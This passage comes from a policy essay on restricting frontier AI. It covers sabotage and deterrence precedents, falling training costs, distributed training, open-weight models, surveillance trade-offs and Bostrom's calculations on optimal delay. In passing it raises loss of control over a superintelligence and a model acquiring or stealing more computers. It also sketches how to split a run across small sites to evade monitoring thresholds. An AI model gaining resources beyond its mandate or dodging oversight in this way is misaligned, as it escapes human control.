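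Sabotage carries less risk of war, but its effects are harder to measure. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Some American officials believed sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), noting that Iran's production of enriched uranium grew during the same period. She argued that Iran may even have benefited, because the attack exposed weaknesses it could then fix. The malware also spread to computers around the world, so a cyberattack on one AI laboratory might also spread beyond its target.

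The United States and Israel turned to open force in June 2025. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and American aircraft then hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

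Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. If enriched further, that was enough for roughly ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. The strikes destroyed machines but also made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who then could not confirm where the uranium was.

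They did not settle the matter either, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, beginning a much larger war. It is too early to say whether the attacks will prevent an Iranian bomb, but twenty years of sabotage, assassinations and bombing show that stopping a determined government can require repeated attacks.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War, including lesser-known cases. They found that some attacks delayed a programme, usually modestly, and that others made the target more determined to get a bomb. Force would probably achieve less against a leading AI power than this record suggests. Attackers chose targets they thought they could hit without a disastrous response, and none of the countries they attacked to prevent a first bomb could retaliate with a nuclear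 weapon.

### Could rivals agree to be vulnerable?

Some proposals are meant to keep MAIM's threat but make the attack itself less dangerous. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Unlike in the original, both countries would agree beforehand to make their new data centres easy for the other to disable.

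Plan A uses two safeguards that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft treaty: off-switches that let each country shut down the other's chips, and data centres in third countries. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's centres, or the staff could destroy the chips first. Either way, each side would lose much of the computing power it had built during the deal, without missile strikes on America or China.

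In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez raised with Kokotajlo an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. If China broke the deal and the United States disabled China's chips, China would disable America's in return, and by then most of the American economy might depend on them. China might gamble that the United States would tolerate a violation rather than cause an economic collapse. MAD does not have quite the same weakness, because a country under nuclear attack has much less to lose by retaliating.

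Kokotajlo replied that governments should lose a lot by pressing the button, since otherwise they would threaten each other's chips over tariffs. They should press it only to stop something worse than losing their own computing power. He conceded that they might hesitate if the danger was uncertain. If an American company claimed to have found a safe path to superintelligence, for example, other governments might not act because they couldn't be sure the company was wrong. So the threat is less credible against a well-meaning project that has made a mistake than against an obvious bid for world domination.

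Making data centres deliberately vulnerable might tempt a rival to strike first. A government that expects to lose its chips also has a reason to rush to build superintelligence while it still has them. Off-switches reduce this danger only if they can shut down the chips before the rush succeeds, and if neither side can secretly disable the switches.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM to more countries. It proposes an international organisation that would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. The organisation could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to chips and models. Every member state could also monitor the facilities and intervene, first with shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, on its own. Spreading this power is meant to stop any one government, or the organisation itself, from using AI to dominate everyone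 else.

The strategy gives an unusual role to countries that don't lead in AI. France, Britain and the European Union would form a coalition open to anyone and announce in advance roughly what they would not tolerate. Supporters argue that an early announcement is safer than a threat made during a crisis and might convince Americans and Chinese that racing is self-defeating. They also criticise ordinary MAIM because two countries with equally capable AI could still race to put it in charge of their factories and armies.

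More countries with off-switches would mean more chances for a mistake. If ten members each had a 2% chance per year of wrongly halting the work, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18% a year. That is tolerable if a halt loses a few days of computing, but not if it destroys the chips. The larger obstacle is that the United States and China would have to put their best chips in shared facilities. European governments could press them to agree, above all through ASML's lithography machines, but probably couldn't force either country, so the strategy would still need their consent.

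### Plan B

The AI Futures Project also considered what the United States should do if China refuses a deal. It contrasts Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan C, the United States slows down only as much as its lead allows. Plan B adds efforts to slow China. Kokotajlo says these could include escalation and perhaps sabotage of Chinese AI, so that the United States could go more slowly without falling behind.

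Lifland would turn to Plan B only if talks with China failed. In the project's short scenarios for its alternative plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. If so, the United States could end up in a conflict that it might have avoided by admitting inspectors.

A simple calculation shows why Plan B is attractive. Suppose the United States is twelve months from AGI at full speed, and China is six months behind. If China keeps up its pace, it needs 18 months, so the United States can delay AGI by only six months and still get there no later than China. If sabotage halves China's pace, China needs 36 months, and the possible delay grows to 24. This gain depends on slowing China for the whole period. A single attack that set China back three months would add only three months to the possible delay.

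The calculation leaves out retaliation. China could sabotage American projects too, which might delay AGI further but would also erode the lead that was supposed to give the United States time for safety work. Both countries would probably become more secretive, and scientists who expected an attack would have less time for careful experiments. A delay caused by mutual sabotage would be less useful than an equally long delay under an agreement.

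American restraint may be a less dangerous way to slow China. Kokotajlo says it might also be the most effective way, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. He suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. China might catch up a little, but it would also have fewer new ideas to copy. This approach requires neither an attack nor China's agreement, but it works only while Chinese developers remain behind.

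Coercion can also make a later agreement harder to reach. Kokotajlo thinks chip export controls have probably made one less likely, partly because smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where all of its chips are. If China later wanted a deal, it could not prove that it had declared them all. Sabotage would give it another reason to hide its chips.

### How much time, and how much risk of war?

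Judging by past attacks on nuclear programmes, a successful attack on an AI programme might delay it by a few months to a couple of years, and a country that wanted a longer delay would have to attack again. The table shows how the risk adds up over ten years if each attack has the same independent chance of starting a major war. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can estimate the chance of war between the United States and China with any confidence.

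| Delay from each attack | Attacks needed for ten years | Chance of war at 2% per attack | Chance of war at 5% per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 33% | 64% |
| 1 year | 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 2 years | 5 | 10% | 23% |

These figures may overstate how well coercion would work. After each attack, the target would hide and protect its projects better, so later attacks would probably gain less time and need more force. The figures could also understate it, because a government might give up after the first attack or be deterred by the threat alone. But Iran and Iraq did not give up after their first attacks, and China has far greater resources than either.

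Coercion could plausibly prevent a dangerous project in a smaller country that depends on imported chips, for as long as the chip supply remained closed. It could at best delay a project in China or the United States. The case for coercion is strongest in an emergency where a rival is clearly about to lose control of a superintelligence and a few months' delay would be enough to change the rival's mind. But the attacker could easily misjudge whether that moment had come.

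The threat of force may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. A country that has signed a treaty has accepted inspections and a definition of a violation, so its rivals are more likely to know what it is doing and when to respond. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), argues that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead or who sets the thresholds. Threats do not either, but they might give both governments a reason to negotiate these questions before one gets close enough to superintelligence to frighten the other.

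## Why does restriction get harder each year?

Restrictions on a dangerous AI capability have to last as long as the capability stays dangerous. They get harder to maintain over time because building a system with that capability gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

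A rule that at first covers a few companies may therefore have to cover thousands of companies and universities, and eventually individuals. This is the main argument against trying to restrict an AI capability permanently. It is a weaker argument against trying to delay one, since costs may take years to fall that far.

The number of developers matters because a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose each developer who can build a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of publishing it, misusing it or losing it to thieves. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5% with five such developers and about 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99^100). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. It adds that a small team with a model's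 weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

### How a fixed limit loses its force

Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous capability today, and that methods become 3× as efficient each year. After t years the same capability takes 10^26 / 3^t, which falls below 10^24 when

t = log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Hardware also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, which is 1.4× a year. The cost of the training run then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each year. If it starts at $100 million, it drops below $1 million when

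t = log(100) / log(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

The last column of the table assumes, as Epoch AI does, that a training run gets 30% of a chip's top speed.

| Years from now | Training compute needed | Cost | Today's H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 10,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $5.7 million | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $320,000 | 130 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | $18,000 | 15 |

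The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. If these limits stayed fixed, developers could ask for permission to train the dangerous model after 4.2 years, and would no longer need permission after 8.4. After six years, a developer willing to cheat could train it within a year on the sixteen H100s that the treaty leaves outside monitored sites. To keep the capability out of reach, officials would have to cut both limits to a third each year, so that after about four years the ban would start at 10^22 FLOP.

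Existing laws have a milder version of this problem, because they mostly require developers to test and report on large models rather than forbid them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. After 2.1 years in the example, a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model would fall below the European threshold.

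A fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer remarkable as chips get cheaper and more developers can cross it. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that took more compute to train than GPT-3. Regulators can raise the threshold to spare ordinary models or lower it to catch dangerous small ones, but they can't do both with a single threshold.

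Bernardi and colleagues think rules based on relative performance may remain more practical. For example, a rule for the ten most capable models in the world would always cover about the same number of developers. But it would stop covering last year's best models once better ones pushed them out of the top ten, even if the older models were already dangerous.

### The access effect and the performance effect

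Pilz and colleagues describe the falling cost with a simple function. If a developer invests i dollars in training compute, it gets a model with performance p:

p = f(i)

Better chips and methods raise the efficiency (f) of AI investment over time. The access effect is that reaching a given performance (p) takes a smaller investment (i), so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, so a developer that spends the same amount every year still gets better models.

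Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $1 million. On the figures above, the follower can train the leader's present model in 3.2 years. The follower then has the dangerous capability, but it is still a hundredfold behind in effective compute, because the leader's $100 million by then buys 100 times as much as it does now.

Leading AI developers have increased their spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Leaders also keep their best methods to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A leader can therefore pull further ahead of most other developers even while its older capabilities spread.

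The performance effect can make up for the access effect when the outcome depends on who has the better model. A trading program slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit, and a company with this year's model may be able to defend its network against a criminal with last year's. The performance effect helps much less when the harm depends on reaching a certain level of skill, as with designing a pathogen, which is no less deadly because someone else has a better model than its designer.

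The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task can't improve much further. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power now gives a leader almost no advantage on that task, and everyone else has caught up.

A restriction can itself create a ceiling, for example if governments hold the leaders at a fixed level of capability, as Plan A would until both countries agreed to raise it. The performance effect then stops for the leaders, while the access effect continues for everyone below them. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' budget would reach the ceiling in 3.2 years. If governments capped training compute instead, the leaders would still benefit from better methods but not from cheaper chips. The same developer would then need log(100) / log(1.4), or 13.7 years, to afford a run as large as theirs.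 A compute cap therefore preserves the gap for longer, but only because the leaders' models keep getting more capable.

### From the data centre to the laptop

Running a finished model has also become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the price per token (a word or part of a word) for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. *The Price of Progress* adds that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so the best performance has become more expensive even as last year's has become cheaper.

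The compute needed for training seems to follow a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year for a given capability, which is within the wide range of published estimates. At that rate, the training run in the example would need less than 10^24 FLOP after 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

Models that people can run at home are close behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B equalled that model's medium setting on a broad index of tests. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters and, when compressed, runs on a MacBook. *Qwen 3.8 27B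 scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, more than 60 times as many.

Better hardware explains little of this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory both in May 2024 and two years later. Over that time, the score of the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47, which shows how much people gained from better models on nearly the same machine. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but nothing suggests that a model scoring 20 on the index is twice as intelligent as one scoring 10.

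The true lag may be longer than these comparisons suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Small models also know less. On a test of factual knowledge that subtracts marks for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Small models partly make up for their size by reasoning for longer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the newer model scores 20 points on a later, harder version of the index, but only 10 when it answers without reasoning first. With reasoning, it takes about 29 minutes per task, nearly twice the median for comparable models. Someone with one laptop may therefore have last year's capability but be unable to use it at the scale a company can.

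The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues, probably correctly, that laptop models will never satisfy most people, because by the time a laptop can run something as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, users will consider it too weak to be useful. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough for the job, even if better ones exist.

Supporters of restriction can fairly point out that companies with large clusters train these models and then choose to publish the weights. If governments stopped the few companies that publish them, people with ordinary computers would have to steal a model or wait until they could afford to train one. The short lag on consumer machines is partly a result of policy, and governments could lengthen it, though they could not recall models already released.

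### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. This makes large training runs easier to find. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an alternative called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. In an experiment with eight groups of chips, this worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

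Late in 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over three continents. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind were roughly a thousandth the size of frontier runs, but were growing faster.

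The method is a bigger problem for limits on the size of a site. After four years in the example, training the dangerous model takes 130 H100s running for a year. A developer could divide them among nine sites with at most sixteen chips each, which would be exempt from monitoring under the draft treaty and too small to detect by satellite.

Memory limits what small sites can do, however. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the largest model they could train this way has about 80 billion parameters. Researchers can split a bigger model across sites, but then the sites have to exchange more data. Spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so controls on chip sales would still make the run harder.

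### Can governments slow the fall in cost?

The most direct reply to the argument from falling costs is that governments can restrict the research and chip development that make costs fall. The table shows how long the cost of a $100 million training run would take to fall to $1 million under different assumptions. The 1.73× in the fourth row is the remaining gain from better methods if a ban halves their rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude.

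| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly improvement in computing power per dollar | Time for the cost to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6× (Epoch AI) | 1.4× | 2.2 years |
| 3× | 1.4× | 3.2 years |
| 3× | None | 4.2 years |
| 1.73× | None | 8.4 years |
| 1.2× | None | 25 years |

Freezing the price of chips helps a little, and slowing research helps much more. If governments could reduce progress in methods to 1.2× a year, restriction would remain manageable for a generation, because they would only have to lower their thresholds slightly each year and the number of developers to watch would grow slowly.

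Nobody has tried such a ban, so there is no direct evidence about how far it would slow research, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Barnett's study suggests that a ban would have to reach researchers with as few as eight H100s. Secrecy, a weaker measure, hasn't kept the leaders' capabilities from spreading. The best open-weight models have been only four months behind the leaders on average in 2026, partly because their developers can learn from the leaders' finished models.

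An estimate by Gundlach and his colleagues gives the ban's defenders some support. It found that methods improved only about 20-fold in a decade for developers limited to very small runs. At that rate, 1.35× a year, the compute needed takes 15 years to fall a hundredfold. If the pattern holds more widely, people who have only a few chips will benefit less from new methods than the overall trend suggests. But the estimate leaves out better training data, and the progress of laptop models since 2024 is hard to reconcile with such slow improvement.

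The case for limiting chips is firmer because it depends less on guesses about research. Fewer chips mean higher prices, and old chips eventually fail. A production limit would have to cover gaming chips too, or people would build small clusters from them. It also wouldn't remove the chips already in private hands, which would keep working for several years.

### Could the leaders' defences keep up?

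If leading developers always have better models, they might use them to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models could find weaknesses in software before less capable models can exploit them. Leading developers can also run far more copies of a model than an attacker can, which would help even if both sides had equally good models. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in the year to November 2026.

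Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That gives defenders about half a year with better tools than attackers can download. They may have less time in future, since *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found the gap had shrunk during the year.

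Having the better model doesn't help defenders if their fixes reach people too late. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals where the flaw is. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Although defenders had found and repaired the flaws first, users would still have been exposed until the update arrived.

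Faster updates would close that gap, but Pilz and colleagues note that automated defence may need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. A hospital or a power company could reasonably hesitate to give an AI that much control.

Biology looks worse for defenders, though this argument rests more on reasoning than on data. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Some biological tools have also needed little compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a few thousand times less than GPT-3. Protein predictors have many good uses, but similar tools might help someone design a weapon, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would not cover them.

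Defenders can plausibly stay ahead in cybersecurity if they act quickly, but it is much less clear that they can in biology. Policymakers who rely on better defences have to determine separately for each kind of attack whether defenders can stay ahead.

### Do some capabilities always need large scale?

The computing power needed for a given capability can't keep falling forever. There must be a minimum, whatever the method, and if it is high enough, only large organisations will ever have that much.

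There is evidence of this for factual knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on the test described above, while a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close the gap by reasoning for longer. But a small model can look up facts it hasn't memorised, so its lack of knowledge hinders misuse only if the dangerous facts are hard to find.

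The human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, suggests that no law of nature requires human-level AI to exceed the draft treaty's limit. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of a single H100, is more likely than not enough to match what the brain does. A thirty-year-old has lived for roughly 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations in total. This leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth, and nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently.

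It is easier to believe that having a very large effect on the world takes many chips. A company would need many chips to run a million AI researchers at once. Someone who trained a highly capable model in a basement could run only a few copies, at least until the model earned or stole access to more computers.

### Criminals with old models and the first superintelligence

How much the falling cost matters depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. To track who is closest to AGI, a government can watch the few developers with the largest clusters. But if it wants to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict that ability wherever it appears, however cheap it becomes.

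Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner replies that this could work for a couple of years but not indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by tracking enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would use the time before a capability spreads (the adaptation buffer) to prepare for it.

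Toner's argument is convincing for misuse, and the data on laptop models support it. She says it does not cover the danger that people lose control of a superintelligence. She also notes that export controls can't stop anyone from putting eight chips in a basement, but may well limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. As long as the leading developers keep racing, they will almost certainly build the first superintelligence, and it matters little that someone else could build one cheaply ten years later.

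If the leading developers halt, the frontier stops moving, and the compute needed for superintelligence falls over time, as it does for any fixed capability. Suppose superintelligence would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. If methods improve 3× a year, the requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP in 10.5 years. If a ban on research halves the rate of progress, to about 1.7× a year, that takes 21 years, and if it cuts progress to 1.2× a year, 63 years. Any of these would be a long delay by the standards of current proposals, but only the last comes close to prevention, and it depends almost entirely on the ban on research.

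Pilz and colleagues also expect a pause to work only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability. The longer it lasts, the more people will be able to break it, and even global coordination with strict oversight of computing power might not be enough. Defence is a poor answer here because leaders who have paused have no superintelligence to stop someone else's, and one they could not control would be no use.

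The cost of superintelligence may fall more slowly than the price data suggest. Those data all describe capabilities that somebody had already demonstrated, and copying a capability is easier than developing it first. During a halt there would be no superintelligence to copy, so a small secret project would have to find the last steps by itself, with few chips for experiments.

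## What does long enforcement cost?

The computing power needed to break a halt keeps falling, so a halt that lasts for decades has to cover more people every year. Governments might end up monitoring private citizens, and a few states or companies might end up with the only powerful AI. Everyone would also wait longer for any benefits of AI. A delay of a year or two mostly avoids the surveillance and the concentration of power, but it still postpones the benefits.

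### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. For example, he imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept that secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium.

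Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

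Bostrom sees little hope of changing the motives of every such person, so the remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance. He sketches an extreme form of policing, the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year.

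Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and does not recommend building the surveillance system, which he acknowledges could protect despots from rebellion. His claim is conditional, and a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often overlook this. But Bostrom notes that the system would take years to build, while warning of a threat might come only days or hours ahead. A government that wanted the protection would have to build the system early and leave it on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

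Frontier AI is not a black ball of this kind today, because training it takes tens of thousands of chips. It would be much closer to one if anyone could train or download a superintelligence.

Toner thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely would damage freedom and still fail. She notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology, and asks those who don't want it to avoid implying it. When she presses advocates of non-proliferation, many turn out to want something much milder, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She supports such a delay, so her charge of authoritarianism applies mainly to a permanent ban.

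In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer three criteria for recognising an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms that are expected but not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency order. The more criteria an intervention meets, the better the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American chip controls modest.

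The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues meets the first criterion. Whether it meets the second depends on the danger. A company that loses control of its own superintelligence is responsible for what follows, but when a terrorist uses a company's model, the attacker is someone else. The treaty's research clause would also restrict many scientists who would never build anything dangerous. The treaty does not meet the third criterion, because a treaty that legislatures debate and ratify does not bypass normal government. The criteria therefore count less against a treaty on superintelligence than against the restrictions on misuse that Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

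Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. A government that starts by testing models might go on to license developers, ban open-weight models and stop researchers from moving abroad. People would then demand similar restrictions on other new technologies, and state power would expand permanently. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Scher and colleagues do this, but the measures they would accept already include tracking where researchers work.

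### When is it enough to watch data centres?

Supporters of restriction reply that they want to regulate data centres, not people. A large data centre belongs to a company that already deals with tax auditors and safety inspectors, and counting its chips doesn't intrude on anyone's home. Even under the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, inspectors would mostly visit companies and universities.

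This is a good reply while dangerous training runs need thousands of chips. Once better methods cut that to about fifteen, police will be looking for two servers in an office or a garage. They will also make more mistakes. If they wrongly investigate 1% of the people they watch each year, watching the 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies will produce 50 mistaken investigations, compared with 100,000 if they watch ten million owners of powerful computers.

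The reply also fails as soon as the rules cover research. Carlsmith finds monitoring chips somewhat scary and monitoring research much scarier, because governments would need an enormous surveillance apparatus to be confident that no secret project existed anywhere. This creates a dilemma for supporters of a long halt. Slowing research is the best way to keep dangerous training runs large, and so to confine inspections to data centres, but a ban on research requires monitoring researchers from the start.

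A halt of a few years probably doesn't need such a ban. Carlsmith guesses that if a large coalition limited computing power, it could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer.

### Who would still have powerful AI?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and the states that write an AI restriction could exempt themselves too. A national security exemption would push AI work from companies into the armed forces, as Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The public would know less about the work, and officials would have more opportunity to use AI to seize power.

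An exempt project's advantage grows with time. Suppose everyone else stops, and one laboratory keeps the same chips but triples the efficiency of its methods each year. Its effective compute is 3 times everyone else's after one year and 243 times after five.

Regulation does not have to concentrate power in this way. Carlsmith points out that American aviation officials certify aircraft without building any, and that manufacturers go on competing. A national regulator could approve AI models in the same way. This is harder between rival countries because there is no neutral party to approve the models. An American company might have to reveal its methods to show an international body that its next model was safe, and the US government would assume that the body's Chinese staff would pass them on.

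The countries could share all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also build AI in one joint project or let the strongest country police the others, but either option would concentrate a great deal of power. A complete halt avoids the problem at first, since nobody needs approval for a new model, but the problem returns when somebody wants to end the halt.

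Plan A, which would let AI advance up to a ceiling, has a related weakness. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop the officials who set the ceiling from creating artificial scarcity for their own profit. Another quoted Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect non-proliferation to increase market concentration, though they accept that it might help contain a superintelligence.

Unrestricted development can concentrate power as well, because whoever wins the race might dominate everyone else. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown might help by giving people time to strengthen checks and balances, but he is unsure about the overall effect. The risk of concentrated power is mainly an argument against long restrictions and restrictions with exemptions. A leader that pauses only until a rival catches up avoids most of this risk, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it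 ends by itself. But even a short delay can shrink democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge this trade-off.

### The price of waiting

The benefits lost are a reason against a short delay as well as a ban. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence under human control could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, a one-year delay would lose the lives that superintelligence could have saved in a year. New treatments would still need clinical trials, but those trials would also start a year later, so the need for them would not reduce the loss.

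A restriction would not have to block all of these benefits. Training the protein model AlphaFold, for example, took too little computing power to need approval under the draft treaty. Carlsmith agrees that narrower or less agentic systems could provide many of the benefits, though he expects more to be lost than advocates of such systems hope.

Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than medicine. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which an AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner decides how long to run it, and the choice depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts much more risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra money does.

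Bostrom's own calculation is about length of life, and it counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching superintelligence now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

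(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The result counts against a permanent ban but not against a delay, and it depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. People then live longest on average if they wait

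t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or launch at once if the result is negative. The last column of the table gives the risk below which further waiting costs more life than it saves.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
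| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

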